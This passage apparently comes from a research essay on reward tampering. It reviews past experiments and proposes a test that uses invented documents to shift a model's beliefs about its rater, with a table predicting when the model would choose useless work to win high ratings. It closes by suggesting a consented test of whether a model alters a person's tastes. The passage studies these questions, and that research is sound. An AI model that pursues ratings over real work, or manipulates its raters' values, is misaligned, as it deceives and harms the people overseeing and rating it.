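None of the tests described so far used real people whose values the agent could change. Opryshko's team used simulated robots and gridworlds. Hibbard's fixed-date design exists only on paper. The experiments on learning hidden preferences and on path-specific objectives used simulated people, and the REALab tests of decoupled approval used a neural network as the rater. The MONA experiments also used automated feedback.

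The dispute about reward is easier to test, because it doesn't require changing anyone. Researchers could train a model on tasks where good work always gets the highest rating, and then use invented documents, as Højmark's team did, to change two of its beliefs. One is whether the rater now favours W, which gets the work done, or M, which gets nothing done. The other is whether anyone will act on the ratings, for instance by retraining the model. If the model believes that the rater favours M, the choices should be:

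| What the model pursues | Someone will act on the ratings | Nobody will act on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| good work | W | W |
| high ratings as a means to something else | M | no reason to choose M |
| high ratings for their own sake | M | M |

If models chose M more often in the last column as training went on, reward would have become a goal in Turner's sense. If they chose M only when someone would act on the ratings, Turner would be right about their final goals, but designers would still have to assume that models pursue high ratings whenever the ratings matter. If models chose W in both columns, the incentives in the proofs would be a poor guide to what trained models pursue, though designers could still use them to predict which accidents training would reinforce.

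The researchers would need unfamiliar tasks, since a model might also choose M out of habit, and they would have to check that the model believed the documents. A version with real raters could use a mild, reversible change that the raters had agreed to in advance, such as a shift in their taste in wallpaper. The researchers could then see whether a model that leaves a scoring program alone also leaves a person's taste alone when changing that taste would raise the model's ratings.
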